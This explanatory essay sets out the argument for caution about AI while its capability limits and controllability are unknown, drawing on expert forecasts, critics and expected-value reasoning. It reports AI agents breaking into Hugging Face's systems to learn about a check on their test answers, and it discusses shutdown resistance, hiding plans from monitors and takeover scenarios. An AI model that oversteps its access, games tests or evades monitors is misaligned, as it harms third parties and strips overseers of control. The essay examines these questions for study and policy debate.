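# Acting with caution while AI's limits and controllability are unknown

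## What is the argument for caution?

The argument for caution about artificial intelligence (AI) is that nobody knows how capable AI can become, or whether people could control AI more capable than themselves. Losing control could be an irreversible disaster. Its proponents conclude that governments and companies should make some sacrifices now to guard against losing control, before anyone has shown that it is likely. Many critics would rather let development continue until stronger evidence of danger emerges.

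In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME magazine on October 3, 2026, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving used to be chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, and before that worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The figure is not meant to be precise. Irving uses it to show that several of the most basic debates about AI are still open, expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and concludes that AI development should be paused now.

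Irving's 50% isn't based on counted cases, as an insurer's figure would be, and couldn't have been. But the argument depends little on the figure. At 5%, the debates would be just as open and the timing just as bad. Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, made this point in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 while declining to give any number. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as telling the audience that the danger was plausible enough to prepare for, whether they put it at 5%, 50% or 90%.

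Some people favor caution without feeling much alarm. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) argues that when the stakes are this high, uncertainty is itself a reason to get many people to think hard about the problem. If mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, that would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

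### Two questions and three possible states

Underneath all of this lie two questions. How capable can AI become? There may be a capability limit, a level of ability beyond which AI systems cannot go, or can go only very slowly. And is AI controllable, meaning that people can reliably direct, correct and stop a system, including one more capable than they are? The possible answers leave three states that the world could turn out to be in:

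- **State A:** capability levels off.
- **State B:** capability keeps rising and control holds.
- **State C:** capability keeps rising and control fails.

State A is reassuring only if AI levels off early enough. Irving thinks an AI system would need just four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination between agents. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarizes Irving as saying that companies already train AI for something very close to these skills. If AI leveled off after gaining them, people would still face the problem of controlling it.

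Christiano's account of an "AI takeover" describes state C fairly well. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records a version from the Toronto lectures, in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

The philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) divides the possibilities a little differently. It starts from a two-premise argument for doom (AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity) and describes four ways the argument could fail. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity could ban the research, AI systems could have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable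 the dangerous systems. The scientific barrier is state A, and reliable detection is state B. A ban is a possible response to the problem, so it belongs with the precautionary measures, the costly steps that people take to reduce a possible harm before anyone has shown it to be likely.

If AI systems have good goals because people know how to instill them, control holds and the world is in state B. But a system that nobody can direct or stop might also turn out to be benign by luck, in which case control would have failed without a catastrophe. So state C isn't a disaster by definition, and the argument needs a separate premise to conclude that it would be one.

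### The argument in numbered steps

1. Nobody has settled how capable AI can become, or whether people can control AI more capable than themselves.
2. If capability keeps rising and control fails, the result would be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Useful evidence about whether this is going to happen may come too late to act on.
4. Some precautionary measures cost far less than the catastrophe would.
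5. So people should take some of those measures now.

The ignorance in premise 1 is *deep uncertainty*, which differs from *risk*. With risk, the outcome is open but people know the odds. Car insurers don't know whether a given driver will crash this year, but they can use records of very many similar drivers to price the chance. Deep uncertainty means that nobody can give odds on grounds that other well-informed people would have to accept. For example, advisers can give a nineteen-year-old percentages for whether a trade will still exist in forty years, but they have no such grounds for them.

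AI looks much more like the choice of a trade. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, which Henry cites, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was phrased. Critics complained that the framing tilted toward alarm. Even one person's estimates can vary widely. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%, and elsewhere putting the existential threat at more than 50%.

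In premise 2, *irreversible* means that nobody can later undo what was done without unacceptable losses, whatever they learn. For a homeowner who isn't sure about the old oak in the garden, wrongly keeping it and wrongly felling it are about equally easy mistakes to make. If they keep it, they can still fell it next year, but if they fell it and miss the shade, they won't live to see another one that size.

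### Where critics get off

Premise 1 has opponents on both sides. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent answered that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Another compared forecasts of unending progress to extending Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) until transistors are smaller than the smallest length that is meaningful in physics. People who think this way expect state A, and if they are right there is little to be cautious about, but they have to be very sure of this to dismiss caution. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations, says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically.

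MIRI's essay also treats the capability question as mostly settled, but in the opposite direction. It argues that human level is not a ceiling, and that AI with human-level generality will probably soon lead to AI that far surpasses people. Readers who are persuaded will also drop premise 1, but they are unlikely to want less caution.

Critics of premise 2 doubt that a failure of control would be the end of the world. Part of the case that it would be comes from the "shutdown problem", the difficulty of designing an AI system that lets people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews the leading informal and formal presentations of that problem and doubts that they do much to support fears of an existential catastrophe. This doubt is reasonable, since a system could resist being switched off, cause great expense and trouble, and still leave humanity in charge. But not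 every failure would necessarily be so limited, and premise 2 concerns systems more capable than the people trying to stop them.

The industry's working practice conflicts with the argument for caution at Premise 3. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response, which it calls iterative deployment. People who trust this method expect useful evidence to arrive gradually and early enough to act on. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the company's launch safety reports, resigned and criticized the method in *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces his objection that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. A defender of the method can accept periodic failures, since the purpose is to learn from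 them. The two sides disagree about whether the first serious loss of control would be small enough to learn from.

Irving thinks it might not be. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he said that developers who try to build a strong model and get a weak one notice and try again, but if they fail badly enough at giving a model the right goals, they may not get a second attempt. Irving also distrusts the experimental evidence so far, because all of it comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. He gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Its trainers had taught it to answer factual questions and had made it fairly good at not saying racist things. After they trained it on poetry as well, it still answered questions decently, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems. Its good behavior had not carried over to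 the new kind of task, and the move to AI that surpasses its supervisors would be a much bigger change than the addition of poetry.

Premise 3 requires only that good behavior may fail to carry over next time. One anecdote about an old model can't show that it will fail, and Irving allows that generalization may improve as models do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, also argues from uncertainty. It says governments should set conservative limits rather than risk overshooting, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. Governments that wait face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting too late on strong evidence.

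Other critics think caution requires large sacrifices. The measures people actually propose can involve giving up a lot, even though premise 4 can look too obvious to dispute because almost any sacrifice is small next to extinction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* finds that technical fixes for shutdown sometimes carry a high "safety tax", a loss of usefulness that developers accept in return for safety. Irving, who wants a pause, told Reed that it would be a lie to deny the tradeoff, since stronger models do more things better. But he argues that growth would continue for years without new models because businesses have barely begun to exploit the ones they have.

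### The forerunner of 2017

Versions of this argument circulated well before today's AI systems. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on AI at Asilomar in California. Participants drafted and revised a list of principles and kept 23, each supported by at least 90% of them, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Principle 19 in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the Capability Caution Principle, says that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities."

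Taken literally, this only advises against planning on AI stopping at some level without good reason. The institute's own commentary went further. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) called it safer to assume that there are no upper limits, which rules out state A, at least for planning, whereas the literal advice leaves it possible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defended the bolder reading by analogy with cryptography, where designers routinely prepare for the worst case. "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape," he told Conn. This is true if preparing has few downsides, so Yampolskiy was relying on premise 4 without stating it.

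The 90% agreement also included people who wanted different things. Guruduth Banavar of IBM Research endorsed the principle because he didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could be. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed it too ("of course I agree") but complained that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI. He feared it would distract people from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Weld's objection bears on premise 4 because precaution uses up attention as well as other resources.

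The companion Risks Principle called for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact" against catastrophic risks from AI. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) reports two complaints about it that apply equally to the numbered argument. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 percent. If the harm is large enough, its expected impact still outweighs everything else, which suggested to Lin that the calculation could mislead. Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, said that the attention a risk deserves depends on how much good the attention would do. A large risk that nobody can reduce may therefore deserve less attention than a smaller, reducible one.

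Premises 1 to 4 compare the cost of a measure with the size of the catastrophe, but leave out how likely the catastrophe is and whether the measure would make it less likely. Henry holds that the odds should determine how much people spend on understanding AI, not which direction they take. With odds as small as Lin's, the right amount might be nothing. Step 5 follows only if the chance of state C is more than negligible and at least one affordable measure would reduce it. Both claims need their own evidence. Even then, the conclusion supports only *some* measures. Irving's pause is a much stronger recommendation, and a person could accept all five steps and still oppose it.

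### Two meanings of "waiting"

People on both sides of this debate recommend waiting, but they mean opposite policies. Some want developers to slow or postpone more capable AI until people understand it better (*delay*), while others want development to go on unrestricted until stronger evidence of danger appears (*waiting for evidence*). Irving supports delay and opposes waiting for evidence. In the treaty proposal's question "Why not wait and pause later?", "wait" means letting AI development continue.

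Waiting for evidence requires those who fear a catastrophe to show that it is coming. Delay shifts the burden of proof to those who want to build AI, who have to show that it will stay under control. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, finds a similar reversal in the work of Cappelen and colleagues. In most debate, the assumption is that humanity survives and the question is what might kill it, whereas Cappelen and colleagues have the decision-maker assume that powerful AI destroys humanity and ask what might save it. The Future of Life Institute's September 2025 statement explicitly puts the burden on the builders by calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably.

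*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies the precautionary principle to AI with general intelligence. The principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions against serious or irreversible harm. The paper treats this as a shift in the burden of proof rather than a prohibition, so a developer who met the burden could go ahead.

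## Why are both questions still unresolved?

No AI system yet surpasses people at everything, so nobody can observe the limits of AI capability or try to control such a system. Researchers have to extrapolate from weaker ones. During 2026 they learned a good deal about how fast AI is improving, but much less about whether people could still control it as it improves.

### The case against a limit near human level

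In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that once people have found a way to automate a mental task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than any person. The essay's main example is the board game Go, in which AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within about a year. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human games and surpassed every human player in three days.

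MIRI expects the same elsewhere, largely for physical reasons. Modern transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can redesign a digital system after releasing it, and can sometimes give it ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Evolution was much more constrained. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which can't widen much before walking upright becomes difficult. It would be a strange coincidence if the brain size this allows were also the upper limit of intelligence.

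This is a good argument against a limit exactly at human level, but it is weaker evidence about how long AI would take to pass that level. On the forum LessWrong, where *The Problem* also appeared, one commenter called the Go example cherry-picked. In chess, mathematics, essay writing, coding and recognizing dogs in photographs, AI could do the task at some level long before it outdid everyone. Go counts as a case of AI quickly passing humans only if "playing Go" means beating one of the top thousand professionals. A commenter who defended the essay conceded that it exaggerated, and suggested a milder claim, that people usually can no longer compete with AI within a handful of years after it first competes with professionals.

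If AI systems about as good as people at software, research and security existed for "a handful of years" before vastly superior ones, people could use the earlier systems for safety work. The critic thought a three-year gap would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

### Why progress might slow

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case for the slow-growth version of a capability limit. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that rapid growth would continue for long after that.

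Thorstad's first reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies spent far more money and labor. By 2014, each unit of research achieved about an eighteenth of what it had at the start. He thinks AI researchers would run into the same trouble, because the easy discoveries would be gone whoever was looking.

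That seems right, but progress wouldn't necessarily slow. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the last. If systems that are twice as capable do four times as much research in a month, the next doubling takes half as long, so progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If they do only one and a half times as much, the next doubling takes a third longer.

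In symbols, let A be the capability of the AI systems that do the research. A simple model of its growth rate g is

g = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant, β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ (lambda) measures how quickly research output rises with capability. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β and slows when it is smaller. Thorstad's examples are evidence that β is above zero. Many believers in an intelligence explosion accept this and build it into their own models, as he points out. Whether λ is bigger is a question about AI systems that do nearly all of the research themselves, and there is no long record of those to measure.

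Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program's work can be sped up without limit and one-tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole program gets at most ten times faster. In general, speeding up a share p of the work by a factor s makes the whole job faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

which never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large s gets.

The same reasoning applies to a company's research staff. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, used it to analyze how much Anthropic gains from AI-written code, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Under the strictest assumptions, if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and code was worthless without that work, instant and free code could at most double their output.

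Bottlenecks may give less protection than they appear to. AI can also take over some of the other work, which raises p. A tenfold ceiling is also high, since research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year.

Thorstad also points to physical limits, since the best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

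The linear gains are hard to interpret, at least for the games. In chess and Go ratings, a fixed difference in points stands for a fixed ratio of expected results. A player 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player 800 points ahead about a hundred times as much. So a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. Whether that counts as slow depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

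Fast growth over many years is weak evidence that the growth will continue through several more orders of magnitude. His best historical warning is world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. It is now on course to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

But a catastrophe may not require an improvement of several orders of magnitude. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If the four dangerous skills on Irving's list, such as hacking and persuasion, are that close, people may be no safer even if Thorstad is right about the intelligence explosion.

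### What the results of 2026 add

In November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

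AI helped settle the Riemann hypothesis, which human mathematicians had worked on for more than a century and a half, so anyone who expected AI to level off below the best of them was wrong. Thorstad didn't expect that, and his argument survives. But the result is a little awkward for his comparison of research to fishing in a pond, because the Riemann hypothesis was about as hard as problems get. We can't tell from one such result how soon AI will run out of problems it can solve.

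METR tested the growth argument more directly. In the late summer and fall of 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

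The estimate draws on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. This might mean that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

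METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the feedback Thorstad doubts has begun, though he mainly doubts that it could last. Ideas may also still be getting harder to find. Chip companies kept up a steady pace for decades while the productivity of their research collapsed, and an AI company could likewise go faster by putting far more work into each discovery. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

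The question is still open partly because outsiders can't see the best evidence about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Publishing that evidence wouldn't be enough to settle the question, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure what to make of it.

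### Tasks that a computer can check

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the finding covers only well-specified tasks.

Developers can train AI intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A model can attempt a million proofs or programs, and software can reward the ones that work without anyone reading them. Nobody can do this for a decision about which line of research to pursue over the next five years, because the results take five years to arrive, and even then people may disagree about whether the decision was right. AI could therefore become superhuman at mathematics and remain mediocre at planning. If the gap lasts, people would go on deciding what is worth doing, which is roughly the future that Arvind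 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe in *AI as Normal Technology*.

In his conversation with Reed, Irving treated this gap as the largest uncertainty about timing. He expects full superintelligence (AI far beyond people at practically everything) within two or three years, but thinks it might take ten or twenty if models stay much worse at "fuzzy" tasks, which require judgment, intuition and long-term planning. He thinks people count on this obstacle too much. AI is already good at many kinds of software and research work, and a lot of AI research consists of tasks with measurable results. If AI systems can improve themselves through those tasks alone, the improved systems might then learn judgment. The Riemann proof doesn't help settle this, because mathematics is the easiest subject to check.

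### The same evidence, at 20% and at more than 50%

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, puts it above 50%. Both mean an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

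Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the relation between λ and β, though they don't use those symbols. Suppose AI systems take over AI research while the supply of chips and human-made data stays roughly fixed. Would each improvement make the next one come sooner, until ten years of progress fit into six months? Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to justify a high probability, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects present weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of training data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

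The two forecasts are closer than they look. A probability of 20% is odds of one to four, and 50% is even odds. Erdil would therefore move from 20% to 50% if he saw one piece of evidence that was four times as likely in a world headed for an explosion as in a world that isn't. Starting from 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely. Experts could easily differ by that much in how they weigh a trend, a benchmark or an anecdote from inside a company. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between them was not huge, and that the world needs a serious plan on either estimate.

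They also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam (a large online games store) and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If only Erdil's prediction comes true, Kokotajlo will have to lower his estimate somewhat, but he has already said that full automation of AI research could take until 2028 or 2029. Both could easily end the year with much the same views they hold now.

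### Why good behavior today settles so little

If capability does keep rising, whether the world ends up in state B or state C depends on control. Developers rely heavily on *alignment*, which means getting a system to have the goals they intend. They can already see how well this works on existing models, and many are fairly pleased. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection over those of an average person, if he had to choose. He wrote this before the incidents of 2026, and he was already very worried about later models.

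Irving told Reed that the leading companies all plan some mix of training models to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models so that oversight keeps pace with ability, and monitoring everything closely for bad behavior. He thinks this could work, but he also thinks nobody has a strong argument that it will. He and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, were already disagreeing about it in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behavior would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected some abrupt change when models passed human level.

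In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter defended MIRI's view by imagining a city that raises a dragon. While the dragon is small, it can do no serious harm, and its keepers gain experience. Once it is big enough to burn the city down, whatever they learned from the young dragon has to work on the adult the first time. The commenter argued that this is true whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up.

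Another commenter replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The two places differ in countless ways, but few of them matter to the machine. So it isn't enough to point out that the dangerous situation differs from the test. Someone has to say which difference would make the safety methods fail. (As it happens, many American appliances would burn out in an Australian socket, which supplies about twice the voltage. Travelers cope because they know about the voltage in advance.)

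The first commenter answered that developers won't know all the differences in advance. Suppose 24 things change when AI becomes able to defeat the people who test it. Careful researchers might notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six by thinking hard, which would leave six surprises. These numbers are made up to clarify the disagreement. If every change needs its own fix and any failure is fatal, then even if each fix has an independent 97% chance of working, the chance that all 24 work is only about 48%. The odds are far better if one robust method takes care of most of the changes together, or if people can recover from some failures.

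The commenter who gave the Australian example was mainly worried about a system that works against its developers. Such a system might behave well because it is still weak, in which case its good behavior would be no evidence of what it would do with more power. Engineers can learn a lot from crash tests partly because cars don't behave differently when they are being tested.

### What computability theory rules out

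In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved mathematically that no single procedure can work out, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's work from 1936. Turing showed that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the *halting problem*. Now suppose that somebody did have a perfect harm inspector. They could use it to solve the halting problem as follows:

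1. Take any program T and input I, and ask whether T stops on I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in a sealed environment where it can't hurt anyone, and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does no harm if T runs forever.
4. So the harm inspector's verdict on the new program also reveals whether T stops.

This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved to be impossible. So the perfect harm inspector can't exist.

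The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about *every* program, including programs written to defeat it. It still allows a checker that sometimes returns "can't tell", and people could refuse to run anything the checker hadn't cleared. People can also still prove that a particular program is safe, especially if its designers wrote it with the proof in mind. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification, although Turing's theorem applies to operating systems too.

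The proof also doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is. It applies to spreadsheets as much as to superintelligence, so it gives no special reason to think that superintelligence is uncontrollable.

The bigger practical difficulty is that today's AI systems are built very differently from seL4. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, instead of developers writing out its behavior line by line, and nobody has a precise definition of "harm" to check those numbers against. A cautious inspector would probably answer "can't tell" about every large model in use. The theorem doesn't rule out a purpose-built system that people could prove to be safe, but nobody knows how to build one that is also highly capable.

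### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an operation of about 1,200 agents. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and a colleague spent six days at OpenAI investigating it for METR, with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. They concluded that the agents had broken in to find out about a check on their test answers, a check OpenAI never ran.

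Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treat the break-in as one in a series of failures. They say that agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that the public learned only in August how much worse things had been than the company's first announcements implied. They are campaigning against superintelligence, so they have a reason to favor the bleakest version of events. But there is no doubt that a leading developer lost control of its own systems badly enough for them to attack another company.

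The agents were trying to do well on a test, which shows that dangerous behavior doesn't require hatred of people or grand ambition. Their behavior also shows that a loss of control can begin well before AI surpasses people at everything, which makes state A less reassuring.

The break-in is much weaker evidence about whether more capable systems can be controlled. OpenAI had monitors that read the models' written reasoning, but they weren't running during the evaluations. According to the public account that MINT Research summarizes, they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. So an optimist can fairly say that, for these agents, people failed to use a method of control that would have worked, and that the remedy is to switch it on. But the monitors work only as long as models put their plans into words that people can read, and nobody knows whether much more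 capable models will keep doing that.

Hugging Face survived and investigators could reconstruct what happened, so the incident was the kind of failure people can learn from, as defenders of trial and error would hope. Cotra's interview with Patel, *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), opens with a less hopeful line: "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

### Specialists on how hard alignment is

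Even people who agree that the danger is great disagree about how hard it would be to avoid. In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI and has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, at a research conference called ILIAD III. The forum user gustaf (2026) published the debate as *Transcript*. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they thought the other might reject, and the listener held his hand higher the more strongly he disagreed. Irving held his hand high when Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors".

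Yet Irving wants AI development to pause now. He and Yudkowsky are both alarmed about AI, but they disagree strongly about whether humans can solve the central problem. Yudkowsky's claim is also partly about institutions, since hurried companies might fail to find a solution or use it properly even if one exists.

Some of Irving's hope comes from setting capable systems against each other. He illustrated the idea for Reed with Lyndon Johnson, the future US president. As Senate majority leader, Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he waited in the chamber until enough opponents had gone out for a snack. Irving blames the poorly designed rules and the lack of an equally sharp opponent. A second Johnson on the other side would have told everyone about the tactic, and they could have fixed the rule. Similarly, AI systems with opposing aims might expose each other's tricks to human judges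 who would never have spotted them alone. This is one form of *scalable oversight*, the attempt to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and Irving and Yudkowsky spent much of their debate on it.

The approach depends on the judges recognizing a trick once somebody has pointed it out. Senators understand votes and snacks, but they might not understand an argument between two superintelligences about a new computer chip design. The two systems might also have more to gain from each other than from the judges.

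In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He also thinks no single approach known today has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Combining several mediocre approaches could still give good odds. If three each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. But if all three depend on people understanding what a system is doing, they may well fail together. Christiano hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves during the intelligence explosion, but people would need to be able to trust those systems before the solution exists.

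### What research could settle

Some of this uncertainty could shrink without anyone building a more capable system. Researchers could test current models on long, open-ended projects and see whether the gap between these and checkable tasks is closing. Companies could let outsiders measure how much research their AI does and how much harder each advance is to find than the last, which would narrow the range for λ and β at present levels of capability. If Anthropic published what it redacted, other researchers could at least argue about the evidence METR saw.

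Theory could help with control. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, uses mathematical models and small experiments to imitate problems that would arise above human level, such as a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises. He told Reed that he doesn't necessarily expect a complete proof of safety. A useful result might be that one family of training methods works and another fails at a particular obstacle, which companies could then abandon. He also expects AI to do much of the work, since models can already suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. After the Riemann hypothesis, this seems quite realistic. But the mathematics can only cover systems that meet its assumptions, and somebody would still have to find out whether a real AI system does.

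Research of this kind could not find a capability limit that lies well above today's systems. Theory may set an upper bound, but physics allows far more computing than anyone has built, so that bound could be much too high to be reassuring. Developers could discover a lower limit only by reaching it and failing to go further. Even then, they might struggle to tell a lasting limit from a few years of slow progress.

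Control is a little different because developers can learn something at each step. A commenter on *The Problem* argued that methods that had worked throughout a long, gradual rise in capability would, in favorable conditions, probably keep working through one more tenfold increase in effective computing power. That's plausible, and it is the best reason to expect development itself to produce useful evidence. But sooner or later one of those steps will produce a system that could defeat the people testing it, and testing whether they can still stop it will be dangerous if they can't.

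## When does expected value favour caution?

Governments and companies have to decide how fast AI should develop before anyone knows what its limits are or whether it can be controlled. The standard way to compare such choices is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a caterer is planning an outdoor wedding. There is a 30% chance of rain, which would ruin $3,000 worth of food, and a tent costs $500 to hire. Without the tent, the expected loss is 30% of $3,000, or $900, so the caterer should hire it even though the day will probably stay dry. If the tent leaks and would save only half the food, it prevents an expected loss of only $450, so the caterer should not hire it.

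### The break-even rule

In general, suppose a precautionary measure costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk that has probability p and would cause a loss L. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − r) × p × L, but people pay C whether or not the harm was coming. The measure is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

and the break-even probability is C / (r × L). For the caterer this is about 17% with a sound tent and 33% with the leaky one.

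This differs from assuming the worst. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, imagines two new pesticides, one with a 90% chance of causing cancer and one with a 40% chance. A regulator who treats every unproven chemical as deadly has no reason to worry more about the 90% one. Tomasik prefers expected values for this reason, but thinks they still recommend a lot of caution about new and transformative technologies. If such a technology works, people can have it for billions of years, so there is no hurry. (People who are ill now might disagree.)

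For AI, p is the chance that capability keeps rising multiplied by the chance that control then fails. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a rough guide to the first chance. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outdo 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If control then had a 5% chance of failing, p would be 4%.

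The chance that control fails probably rises with the AI's capability. Developers can usually spot what a weak system is doing and switch it off, even if it resists. A more capable system would be better at hiding its plans, and its supervisors would understand less of its work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI ends up slightly more capable than people and a 20% chance that it ends up far more capable. If control fails 2% of the time in the first case and 20% of the time in the second, p is 0.6% plus 4%, or 4.6%. Someone who measured the 2% rate and applied it to both cases would get only 1%.

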